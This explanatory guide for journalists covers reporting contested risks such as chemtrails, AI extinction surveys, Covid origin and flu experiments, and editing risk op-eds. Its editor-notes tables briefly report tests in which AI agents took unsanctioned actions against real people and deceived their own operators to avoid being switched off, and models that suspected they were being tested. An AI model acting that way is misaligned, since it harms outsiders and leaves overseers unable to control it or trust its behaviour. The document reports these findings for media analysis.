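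Some people claim that the white trails behind aircraft, which they call "chemtrails", come from a secret spraying programme. In a 2016 American survey, about one person in ten thought this completely true, and at least another two in ten thought it somewhat true. Politicians in several US states have raised the claim while debating bans on geoengineering, so a reporter covering those bills can't ignore it.

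The claim that aircraft are secretly spraying chemicals concerns something supposedly happening now, so there is evidence to examine. Trails form when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. They vanish quickly in dry air and can spread for hours in damp air, so two aircraft may leave very different trails on the same day. Large-scale spraying would leave unusual chemicals in soil, water and air. In 2016 Christine Shearer and colleagues asked 77 atmospheric chemists and geochemists whether they had come across evidence of a secret programme, and 76 said no. The other cited unusually high levels of barium in the air of one remote area. The experts also examined photographs and test results that believers had published, and nearly all of them thought ordinary explanations fitted better.

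One of Shearer's co-authors, Ken Caldeira, had helped distribute Bill Gates's money for geoengineering research. Believers will certainly bring this up, and a reporter who relies on the survey should disclose it. This connection only slightly weakens the finding, because anyone can check how trails form and have the soil tested.

A news story about a bill could therefore read: "The trails are ice, which forms when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. In a 2016 survey, 76 of 77 atmospheric chemists and geochemists said they had seen no evidence of secret spraying. The bill's sponsor, who says the trails contain chemicals, did not provide any test results." The story includes the sponsor because he is writing a law, but it includes no opposing expert because he has offered nothing for one to assess. The headline should leave the claim out. Rapp told Northwestern University that people tend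 to believe whatever they can easily recall, even if they first heard it as somebody's opinion.

The reporter's correction has to claim no more than the evidence supports. It would be wrong to say that nobody has ever put reflective particles in the sky, because the American start-up Make Sunsets has openly released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide. If the sponsor also says that a real deployment would weaken the Asian monsoon, quoting the 76 chemists in response would create a false impression of consensus, because they answered a different question.

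## Reporting a risk on which experts are divided

A reporter covering aircraft trails can cite 76 experts who agree. Most speculative technology risks have no such majority, and a reporter who has learned to avoid false balance may be tempted to create false consensus by presenting a disputed question as settled among experts. To avoid both mistakes, a reporter needs to find out how expert opinion is distributed before deciding whom to quote.

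### Where to look

A reporter looking for expert opinion on a risk needs a precise question, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, because "Is AI dangerous?" is too vague to produce a usable answer. After writing the question down, the reporter can look for surveys, official assessments, forecasting panels and open letters, roughly in that order.

Surveys are the first source to consult on how experts are divided, because they can include people who would never contact a journalist. However, their results depend heavily on who replies and how the questions are worded.

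The people who write official assessments read the evidence closely and sometimes see secret material. But committees tend to settle on language that every member can accept, and governments have interests of their own. In 2021, four US intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural origin for Covid-19 with low confidence, while the FBI leaned towards a laboratory origin with moderate confidence. In January 2025 the CIA also favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. "Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or unreliable, so leaving the phrase out of a story makes the judgement sound firmer than it is.

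Forecasting panels collect probability estimates from their members and often score them later for accuracy. The members have practice at thinking in numbers, but panels are small and made up of volunteers. Open letters are the weakest evidence of how opinion is divided, because they list only people who agreed to sign.

For each of these, the reporter should note the exact question, the date, how many people the organisers approached and how many answered.

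### What 2,778 AI researchers answered

The best-known figures on existential risk from AI come from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15 per cent of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers to three versions of a question about human extinction, and each participant saw only one version.

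| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median probability in the second row is twice that in the first, even though the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The second estimate was probably higher because the question described how the disaster would happen. The same survey found an even larger wording effect on timing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the corresponding date for automating every occupation was 2116.

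The median answer to the first question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16 per cent, so a headline writer could truthfully use either. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the respondents said 19 per cent or more. Readers would learn far more from "Half of the researchers said 5 per cent or less, and a quarter said about 20 per cent or more" than from either average.

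Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups and found them mostly similar. But they could compare only characteristics they knew for everyone they had invited, and they did not know the level of worry among the 85 per cent who did not reply. Self-selection can matter a great deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly modified version of the first question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5 per cent.

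The survey is also dated. The 5 per cent median was the same in 2022, when only 149 people answered that version of the question, but both surveys predate AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own, so a story that uses the figure should give the year.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Reading the arguments might make sceptics worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to read them. Reporters therefore have reason to ask any AI researcher how closely they have studied the risk itself.

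### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same people repeatedly since the summer of 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the three-year project surveys computer scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers and economists. It compares their answers with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

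LEAP asked its panel of experts what share of them would, in 2030, choose each scenario for AI progress as the closest match to reality. *Introducing LEAP*, which gave the first results, reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would compress years of research into days and outdo any human software engineer. The survey was careful, but this wording is misleading, because an expert who was certain that 23 per cent of a divided panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 per cent chance that everybody would.

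A reader pointed this out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and the institute changed the wording of its report. The post also cited an earlier survey by the institute on existential risk, in which different wording changed the estimated probability 750,000-fold. Reporters seldom have time to read a questionnaire, but when probabilities are very small, its wording may matter more than anything in the summary.

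The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two groups usually expected similar progress, and that when they differed, experts expected more. Even people who agreed on the direction of AI's impact had conflicting reasons. Some attributed high company valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. The two groups have differed more on extinction. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster.

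According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth wave of the survey, from June 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating the question lets reporters see whether the same people have changed their minds. If a new survey asks different people, reporters can't tell whether a different result comes from a change of opinion or a change of sample.

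### What a signature measures

A signature on an open letter shows that someone accepted the text and was willing to say so publicly, but not how strongly they agree, which sentence persuaded them, or how many people declined to sign. A name can also appear on the list without the person having signed. Early versions of the list under a March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development included Yann LeCun, who said he had not signed it.

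The campaign for a Non-Use Agreement on solar geoengineering published an open letter in January 2022, and hundreds of academics have signed it. In February 2023 more than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, signed a rival letter in favour of research on reflecting sunlight. These totals don't show that most experts oppose the technology, because the first campaign recruited across many disciplines, including law and political science, while the second letter's signatories were mainly natural scientists. The letters also called for different things. The 2023 letter supported research without endorsing deployment, and the Non-Use campaign says its agreement would not prohibit climate research as such. A scientist who opposes deployment today but wants better computer models could agree with parts of both.

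A statement can attract many signatories who agree on little, as did the one on Anthropic that the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026. Its signatories called the company "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The center's newsletter reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. Some presumably think Anthropic is building something that could kill everyone, while others think its warnings are an excuse for regulation that would hold back competitors. A reporter could therefore accurately write that more than 1,000 people say Anthropic is unsafe, but not that more than 1,000 experts fear an AI catastrophe.

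Letters are still useful for finding sources. A reporter can call signatories of both geoengineering letters and ask which sentence they would have changed.

### Where 168 scientists stood on Covid-19

A survey of experts can replace an argument about which side has more famous names. In 2023 the philosopher and filmmaker John Halstead was making a documentary about the origin of Covid-19 and could find no data on what most experts thought, according to Medical Brief. He turned to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's results.

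A survey sent to 1,138 specialists, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, got usable answers from 168 in 47 countries. It was anonymous and left out countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as not free, including China. Both choices reduced the danger of retaliation, but the second also excluded the scientists closest to the first cases.

On average, the experts gave a 77 per cent probability to a natural origin, meaning that the virus passed from animals to people without a research accident, and 21 per cent to a research-related accident. The median for a natural origin was 90 per cent. Virologists averaged 82 per cent for a natural origin and epidemiologists 72 per cent, a difference too small to be statistically significant in this sample. About half of all respondents said major gaps in the evidence remained.

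In *Specialist Opinion*, an essay for a group that campaigns against risky virus research, Wain-Hobson noted the low response rate of 15 per cent, though he accepted that this was not unusual. Of the 168 respondents, 136 thought a natural origin more likely than not. If all 970 people who gave no usable answer disagreed, the share among those invited would be 12 per cent, and if they all agreed, it would be 97 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but an ordinary margin of error doesn't cover any of this uncertainty.

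Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) used a different method and reached a similar result. After long online discussions, more than 50 superforecasters put the probability of a natural origin at 74 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, although both groups relied on much of the same published research.

### Two guests out of 168

Suppose a television producer has room for two scientists in a discussion of Covid's origin. The survey by Ackerman and colleagues includes the full spread of answers, so we can compare what viewers would hear with what the experts thought.

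| What viewers get | What they might infer | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| One guest at 2 per cent for a natural origin, one at 98 | Experts are evenly split, or nobody knows | Three experts were at 5 per cent or below and 42 were above 95 |
| One guest at 85 per cent, one at 95 | Experts agree that the origin was natural | 32 experts were at 50 per cent or below |
| A sentence giving the spread | Most experts lean towards a natural origin and a minority does not | The same |

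If the producer drew two names at random from the 168, the chance of getting one from each end of the scale would be 0.9 per cent:

2 × (3 × 42) ÷ (168 × 167) = 0.009

Two guests drawn at random would both think a natural origin more likely than not 65 per cent of the time. In 31 per cent of draws, only one would.

A presenter could say in about ten seconds, "In a 2024 survey of 168 scientists, four in five thought a natural origin more likely than not, and one in five put its probability at 50 per cent or less." The producer could then invite one guest whose estimate is near the median and one from the doubting fifth, and tell viewers which is which. Viewers would then hear the minority view without being led to think that half the field holds it.

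With AI, pairing two guests with extreme views misleads in a different way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent and LeCun at effectively zero. A viewer who split the difference would arrive at about 50 per cent, ten times the median in the 2023 survey. But if the two guests' estimates were 3 and 8 per cent, viewers would not learn that a quarter of the researchers surveyed said 19 per cent or more.

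### "Debunked", and the corrections

Much of the early coverage of Covid-19 presented a laboratory origin as disproved. In February 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, said that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, but admitted that he had no evidence. *The Washington Post* used the words "conspiracy theory" and "debunked" in its headline, and *The New York Times* called the idea a fringe theory. That September the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave its lowest rating to a virologist's claim that scientists had made the virus.

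These reports conflated several claims that needed different evidence. Someone might have built the virus as a weapon, altered it during ordinary research, or collected a natural virus and accidentally caught it. In a March 2020 paper in *Nature Medicine*, five scientists argued from the genome that nobody had deliberately manipulated the virus. This was good evidence against the first two claims but much weaker against the third, because an unaltered virus that escaped from a laboratory would have a natural genome. The paper still dismissed laboratory scenarios in general, and reporters repeated that conclusion along with the one in the *Lancet* statement. Messages that a congressional committee released in 2023 showed that some of the five scientists had privately taken a laboratory escape seriously a few weeks before the paper. They said further evidence had changed their minds.

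PolitiFact withdrew its fact-check in May 2021 and kept an archived copy with a note explaining that its sources' claim had become more widely disputed. Later that month the *Post* removed "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" from its 15-month-old story and added a correction saying that nobody had determined the virus's origin, then or since. Readers can see from both notes what was wrong, which is better than silently changing the text, but the notes came too late for most people who had read the originals.

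These prominent mistakes don't show what share of the 2020 coverage was wrong. Some journalists did better. In April 2020, the *Post*'s own opinion section published a column by Josh Rogin about American diplomats' concerns over safety at a Wuhan laboratory.

News outlets made the corrections without any discovery that the virus had leaked. In May 2021, 18 scientists, including Marc Lipsitch, wrote in the journal *Science* that both explanations remained viable, and journalists realized they had claimed too much. Some virologists think the coverage then gave the leak theory too much weight. *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024) argues that the theory "dominates media attention" without strong evidence.

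Both sides still cite geography as evidence. In testimony to the US Senate, Ebright (2024) stressed that the pandemic began in the city with the world's largest collection of bat coronaviruses related to SARS. The University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic* (2025), by an author of the *Nature Medicine* paper, stresses that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market. A reporter can ask each side to explain the geographic evidence the other cites. Koblentz (2024) told the senators that a natural origin was most likely but that he couldn't rule out a laboratory origin, a view close to that of most of the surveyed experts.

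### One in 1,000 or one in 33 billion

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby's estimate of the danger from flu experiments is very far from the one in Ron Fouchier's rebuttal. Both sides published the numbers they multiplied, so a reporter can work out which ones account for the difference. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that nobody knows anything about the risk.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the risk that a laboratory infection will start a global outbreak. In US records of laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, caught four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. In models, one infected worker had a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying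 the two gives a risk of between 0.01 and 0.12 per cent per laboratory per year, and the paper rounds the upper figure to 0.1.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same records but counted people instead of laboratories. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he assumed fewer than one viral infection per 70,000 worker-years. He then lowered this estimate for each precaution at his laboratory in Rotterdam, where ten people had access.

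| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Fouchier's risk is lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory per year | 0.2% | 0.014% for ten workers | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No reduction | Divide by 10 | 10 |
| Vaccinating workers | No reduction | Multiply by 0.35 | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No reduction | Multiply by 0.2 | 5 |
| An infected worker starts an outbreak | 5–60% | 5–60% before reductions | 1 |
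| Treated workers give off less virus | No reduction | Divide by 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine | No reduction | Divide by 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No reduction | Divide by 2 | 2 |
| **Yearly chance for one laboratory** | **1 in 10,000 to 1 in 830** | **1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion** | **About 40 million** |

The two divisions by 100 together account for a factor of 10,000, so a reporter should ask about them first. The critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby, answered in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time. They called the figure for quarantine unsupported.

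The critics' point that workers may not notice an exposure matters more than any single number. Fouchier multiplied the reductions as if each precaution would work or fail independently. But a worker who doesn't realise she has been exposed won't take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine, so several precautions fail at once. If this happens in one exposure out of ten, and those cases get no benefit from drugs, reduced shedding or quarantine, the top of Fouchier's range rises from one in 33 billion to about one in 7 million per year, with his other numbers unchanged. This modest change makes the risk about 5,000 times higher, though still about 8,000 times lower than his critics' upper figure.

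Fouchier also made good points when he objected that the four infections his critics cited came from laboratories that handled different microbes and often took weaker precautions, and that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no reported infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that their figures might overstate the risk for laboratories with extra protection. But they noted that zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3 ÷ 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is close to the rate they had used. Sealed cabinets also cannot help when someone carries a live sample out of the building believing it is harmless, as had recently happened at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

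Neither side had measured how well the precautions work. Fouchier wrote that no exact figure existed and assumed "at least a factor of 10" for the first set of precautions. When the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz challenged his result and asked for the missing measurement, Fouchier (2015) objected in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* that Klotz had not justified any alternative adjustment.

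A third estimate came from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed the research for the US government. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such work in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply for several laboratories together, but far higher than Fouchier's.

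Redoing the sums also reveals a mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They assumed that 24 to 38 per cent of a population of 7 billion would catch the virus and that 1 to 60 per cent of those infected would die, which gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The 2 million also conflicts with their next step, in which a 0.01 per cent chance of the smallest pandemic produces 2,000 expected deaths a year. A pandemic that killed 2 million would give only 200, so they may have dropped a zero from 20 million. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a later ethical analysis, reprinted both figures side by side.

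A news story doesn't need the whole table. It could say: "Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on accidents at high-containment laboratories in general. Fouchier, whose laboratory does these experiments, assumes that its extra precautions cut the danger more than a millionfold, but nobody has measured whether they do."

### How much evidence is enough?

Experts who agree on every number can still disagree about whether to act. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Anyone judging a claim on incomplete evidence may accept it when it is false or reject it when it is true, and how much evidence they need depends on which error they fear more. If wrongly allowing an experiment would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly stopping it, stopping it makes sense once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 per cent. If the two errors would do equal harm, the threshold is 50 per cent.

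In *Journalism and Public Trust in Science*, Schipani, a philosopher who used to check politicians' scientific claims, argues that most science relevant to policy never reaches the robust consensus that exists on smoking. Elizabeth Anderson's advice to suspend judgement until experts agree would therefore leave the public without guidance on most of the decisions it faces.

Her example is an invented reporter, Natalie, who is writing about masks early in the pandemic. Most of the evidence suggests widespread masking slows the virus, some suggests it makes no difference, and a little suggests it could make things worse. To be accurate, Natalie must report all of this. But research indicates that people tend to distrust science when they hear that scientists disagree, so some readers may go without masks and fall ill. If she leaves out the disagreement to get people to wear masks, she is manipulating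 them.

Schipani proposes that Natalie explain what the best available evidence supports, why some scientists still disagree, and whether those scientists respond properly to evidence and to the public's values. Trust would then depend on how scientists handle challenges rather than on whether they all agree. Reporters should ask scientists what evidence would change their minds, and should also raise readers' values with them, for example by asking why slowing a virus matters more than keeping schools open. Scientists needn't share those values but should be able to explain the choice.

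The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey is an example of responsiveness. He was one of the 18 signatories of the 2021 letter in *Science* that called for both explanations of Covid's origin to be taken seriously. He then studied the locations of the earliest known cases and in 2022 published a paper arguing that the pandemic began at the market. Readers who can't judge the statistics can still see what evidence persuaded him.

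Scientists could learn to describe evidence that would change their minds without meaning it, as a well-coached spokesperson can. Schipani thinks trained reporters could catch them, because such reporters know more than the public even if they know less than the experts. She admits that many reporters lack this training, and a general reporter with four hours to file doesn't have time to get it.

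She also accepts that reporting disagreement will do some harm until the public learns to see science as a process. That harm is serious if readers fall ill, and there is little evidence for the long-term benefit. She cites research in which people who understood how science works were more likely to accept the scientific view of climate change and vaccines, but education may improve both. A German study provides better support. In it, scientists who separated their findings from their political opinions earned more trust, even among people who opposed their advice.

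Time raises another objection, that telling people science involves values could help politicians dismiss it as mere opinion. Schipani answers that the expectation of certainty lets them do this, since they can attack any scientist who falls short of it. She may be right about politicians who demand proof before acting, but her answer is less convincing about those who already say that scientists' politics determine their results.

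Her test also can't always distinguish between two rival experts. Fouchier and his critics answered each other in print, point by point, and both named assumptions that better data could overturn, so both sides would largely pass. The test is more useful against a source who says no accident record could ever change their mind about whether the experiments are dangerous.

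## Choosing and editing an op-ed about a technology risk

A reporter can print Fouchier's estimate beside his critics' and explain why they differ. An op-ed gives the whole space to one author, who picks the evidence and can tell governments what to do. Suppose Dr Callan, the virologist whose one-in-five figure the reporter dropped, sends a newspaper a 900-word op-ed calling for a ban on the flu experiments. The opinion editor then has to do the checking that a reporter would have done.

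### A thousand pitches a day

Callan's pitch is unlikely to be accepted. Kathleen Kingsbury, who runs the New York Times opinion section, estimated that it received at least 1,000 pitches a day (Maher, 2023, *New York Times opinion editor*). It published 113 guest essays that September, or about one for every 265 pitches. Kingsbury said the section turned politicians down 98 per cent of the time. By 2026 the section was running about two dozen guest essays a week, according to CJR's *Almost Persuaded* (2026).

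*New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* calls for essays of 800 to 1,200 words that make an original argument backed by the author's expertise or experience. According to the guidelines, the best essays challenge readers who don't already agree. Kingsbury told Maher that every piece must also be accurate, that its author must have no conflict of interest, and that the editors must not consider it hate speech.

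None of these standards concerns how many experts share the author's view, and editors who look for surprising arguments will tend to receive minority ones. Editors would do well to check how widely experts share the author's view before accepting a piece on a speculative risk. They can accept a minority view as long as the author tells readers in the essay that most experts disagree.

### The op-ed trade

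Callan wrote her own draft, but organisations produce many op-eds in bulk. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published 944 in 2015, of which 73 appeared in top-ten newspapers. The American Enterprise Institute reported 3,385 for the same year. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, two of whom worked at Cato, give these figures in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018). Think tanks employ people to edit and place the pieces, and smaller groups hire public relations firms. Former opinion editors ghostwrite for chief executives, politicians and celebrities as a second career. From informal inquiries, Coppock and colleagues put the going rate at $5,000 to $25,000, depending on how sophisticated the piece is and how prestigious the newspaper. In their experiments, op-eds also changed readers' minds.

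Campaigners on AI risk also use op-eds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, listed op-eds among its channels in its 2024 communications strategy. MIRI admitted that it found the effect of each channel hard to measure.

Some authors now have a chatbot draft their op-eds. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran about 45,000 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal through Pangram, an AI-text detector. The share flagged as containing some AI text rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025, and reached 9 per cent for pieces on science and technology. Veteran columnists hardly used AI. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists used AI most. Two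 members of the team developed Pangram and so have an interest in its reputation, but a rival detector agreed with it on 88 per cent of a sample of news articles.

A year later, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, used Pangram on 310 guest pieces that the same three papers published over a month. Pangram rated ten as at least 80 per cent AI and another 40 as partly AI, so it flagged 16 per cent of the pieces in total. The rise from 3.4 per cent is smaller than it looks, because Russell and colleagues also counted staff columnists. Of the 50 flagged pieces, 12 ran in the Times, 17 in the Post and 21 in the Journal.

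Newspapers have different rules on using AI to write op-eds. Albergotti reported that the Times forbids AI in "developing and drafting guest essays" and that the Post makes authors confirm they did not use it. The Financial Times also bans it from the writing process. In August 2026, the FT added a note to a guest column after readers grew suspicious, and conceded that someone had used AI to shorten it. The Journal defended a piece that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said what mattered was whether the argument was the author's own and whether they had the standing to make it.

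Gigot's test is reasonable, but an editor can't apply it by reading the draft, and an AI detector won't settle the matter either. Pangram rated an essay by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as entirely AI-written. Schnell, who grew up in Venezuela, said he had used ChatGPT only to refine a few arguments and check his grammar. He also said that detectors are biased against people who learned English as a second language.

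In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, the media critic Dan Kennedy asks whether a machine-written op-ed is worse than a ghostwritten one, since somebody else may have supplied the voice in both cases. For a piece about risk, the two pose different dangers. A ghostwriter may be working for an undisclosed client, while a chatbot may invent a study. The 2026 version of *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found AI-generated news articles 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain made-up claims. To help catch both problems, the editor can phone the author, with no press officer on the line, and ask who drafted the piece, who paid for it and how the author arrived at the main number.

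### Avoid the conflict or disclose it?

The reporter found that Callan's clients could gain or lose from a ban. The New York Times expects guest writers to avoid "any conflict of interest or the appearance of such conflict", so it would probably turn her down. She would have a better chance at The Philadelphia Inquirer. Under its *Opinion submission guidelines*, conflicts are "not inherently disqualifying", but authors must declare them. The paper requires disclosure to readers if the author lobbies, otherwise works to influence policy or has a significant financial stake in the subject. The Washington Examiner (2026) also asks writers to declare conflicts with their pitch and to include proof of identity, which might have stopped some of the invented experts.

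Taken literally, the Times's rule would exclude nearly everyone who has worked on an unreleased AI model and most campaigners. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's invitation to public officials to make their own case. In practice, an editor must decide which interests count, and readers don't learn of the decision. A strict rule can also fail without anyone noticing. If ZeroHedge's account of Jasmine Sun's essay on Anthropic is right, Sun had recently received $50,000 from an Anthropic shareholder, and the essay ran without a disclosure.

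The Inquirer's rule therefore suits risk op-eds better, but the editor should also refuse a piece if a party with a stake paid the author to write or place it, because nobody can tell what the author would have written otherwise. The disclosure needs to be near the byline. The Examiner puts its description of the author at the bottom, so readers learn about Callan's clients only after they have read her argument.

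### Checking a draft that predicts the future

Once the Times accepts an essay, the author returns an annotated copy with sources for every factual assertion. In 2023 the section had more than a dozen fact-checkers. They check plain facts, such as the date of a law, and broader claims that may need qualifying, such as that a country is one of the world's most corrupt. They also check whether the method behind a figure is sound, and they prefer a research paper to a news story about it. The author remains responsible for accuracy, and the Times considers an author's past errors when they pitch again. Smaller desks depend more on the author. The Inquirer and the Examiner ask for links to sources, and the Examiner tells writers to check their own claims first.

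The New York Times won't publish a fact that it cannot verify. Applying this rule to forecasts would keep all of them out, because nobody can verify a claim such as a one in five chance of a pandemic. Treating a forecast as pure opinion would be too lenient, because a number looks like a finding. A checker can still test the individual parts of a forecast.

Suppose an author writes that the chance of a laboratory-made pandemic is 1 per cent a year, and that one is therefore "almost certain this century". If the chance stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one pandemic in 100 years is:

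1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

That is likely, but far from almost certain. Over ten years the chance is 9.6 per cent. The checker can make the author change the phrase "almost certain" without judging whether the 1 per cent estimate is right. She can also ask whether that estimate covered one laboratory or all of them.

A fact-checker can't confirm that the 1 per cent figure is right, or that the author has considered every way an outbreak might start. An author who came up with the figure should write "I estimate" and explain the basis. Fact-checking can show that a forecast's inputs are real and its arithmetic is correct, but the forecast may still be wildly wrong.

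British newspapers face a similar rule after publication. The regulator IPSO covers most of the national papers, though not the FT or The Guardian. Its code lets papers campaign but requires them to distinguish between "comment, conjecture and fact". In July 2020 The Daily Telegraph ran a column in which Toby Young claimed that London was probably approaching herd immunity to Covid-19. IPSO found the column "significantly misleading" and required a correction. It did so even though Young had written "probably", because it also examined the science he had offered in support.

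### Ten sentences with an editor's notes

These two invented passages use real test results and survey figures. Each table gives one passage in order. The first author warns about advanced AI.

| Sentence | Kind | What the editor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "In a British government test in July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs." | Fact | The UK AI Security Institute's report. It counted "unsanctioned action", so "attacked" may be too strong for some runs. Add that the testers had switched off the filters against hacking. |
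| "AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 16 per cent." | Attributed estimate | The 2023 survey. The mean was 16 per cent but the median was 5, and the question also covered a permanent loss of human power. |
| "An agent that lies to strangers to finish a task will lie to its owners to avoid being switched off." | Inference | Tests in which agents deceived their own operators to stay running. Even with them, "may" is safer than "will". |
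| "By 2030 these agents will run our power grids, and nobody will be able to stop them." | Inference (a forecast) | Grid operators' actual plans, and who could override the software. Add "I expect". |
| "No company has the right to gamble with everyone's life." | Value judgement | No evidence can prove it, but "gamble" depends on the sentences before it. If those shrink, this one may need to as well. |

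The second author thinks the danger is exaggerated.

| Sentence | Kind | What the editor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "The testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking." | Fact | The same report. Add that in the worst run nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. |
| "The best forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI below half a per cent." | Attributed estimate | The 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent by 2100. Add the date and the AI specialists' 3 per cent. |
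| "Anthropic's newer models behaved far better, so the companies are fixing the problem." | Fact, then inference | The follow-up tests. The newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the researchers could not say whether they had improved. |
| "A machine that people can unplug will never take over the world." | Inference (a forecast) | Who could unplug it, and whether it could copy itself to other computers first. "Never" needs an argument. |
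| "Governments should spend the money on workers who are losing their jobs today." | Value judgement | Figures for the job losses, and evidence that the two causes compete for the same budget. |

An editor who changes "will" to "may" in the warning should be just as hard on "never" in the reply.

### Yudkowsky in TIME

TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) on 29 March, a week after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky argued that the letter asked for too little, and that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions.

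He wrote that many researchers "steeped in these issues" also considered this the most likely result. An editor could have checked that against the 2022 survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss was 5 per cent. "Many" may still be true of the smaller group he had in mind, but readers needed to know how unusual their view was. In the copy from TIME that he allowed others to repost, he also argued that the whole field would close tomorrow if it had to meet the engineering standards for a bridge. A fact-checker can do little with this analogy except ask what the standards are.

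The dispute that followed was mostly about Yudkowsky's policy. He wanted governments to shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear first strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a conventional attack, even if the country that owned the data centre had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The text supports him, since it mentions an airstrike and a risk of nuclear war but never proposes using a nuclear weapon. If an editor had asked him "Who would fire the first nuclear weapon?", he could have included the answer in the essay.

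Other readers understood the proposal and were still appalled. Under a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people share Yudkowsky's worries about AI, one commenter objected to governments committing in advance to strikes on nuclear powers. An editor couldn't have resolved that disagreement, but could have had Yudkowsky address the objection in the essay. He later conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, and the essay should have included that concession.

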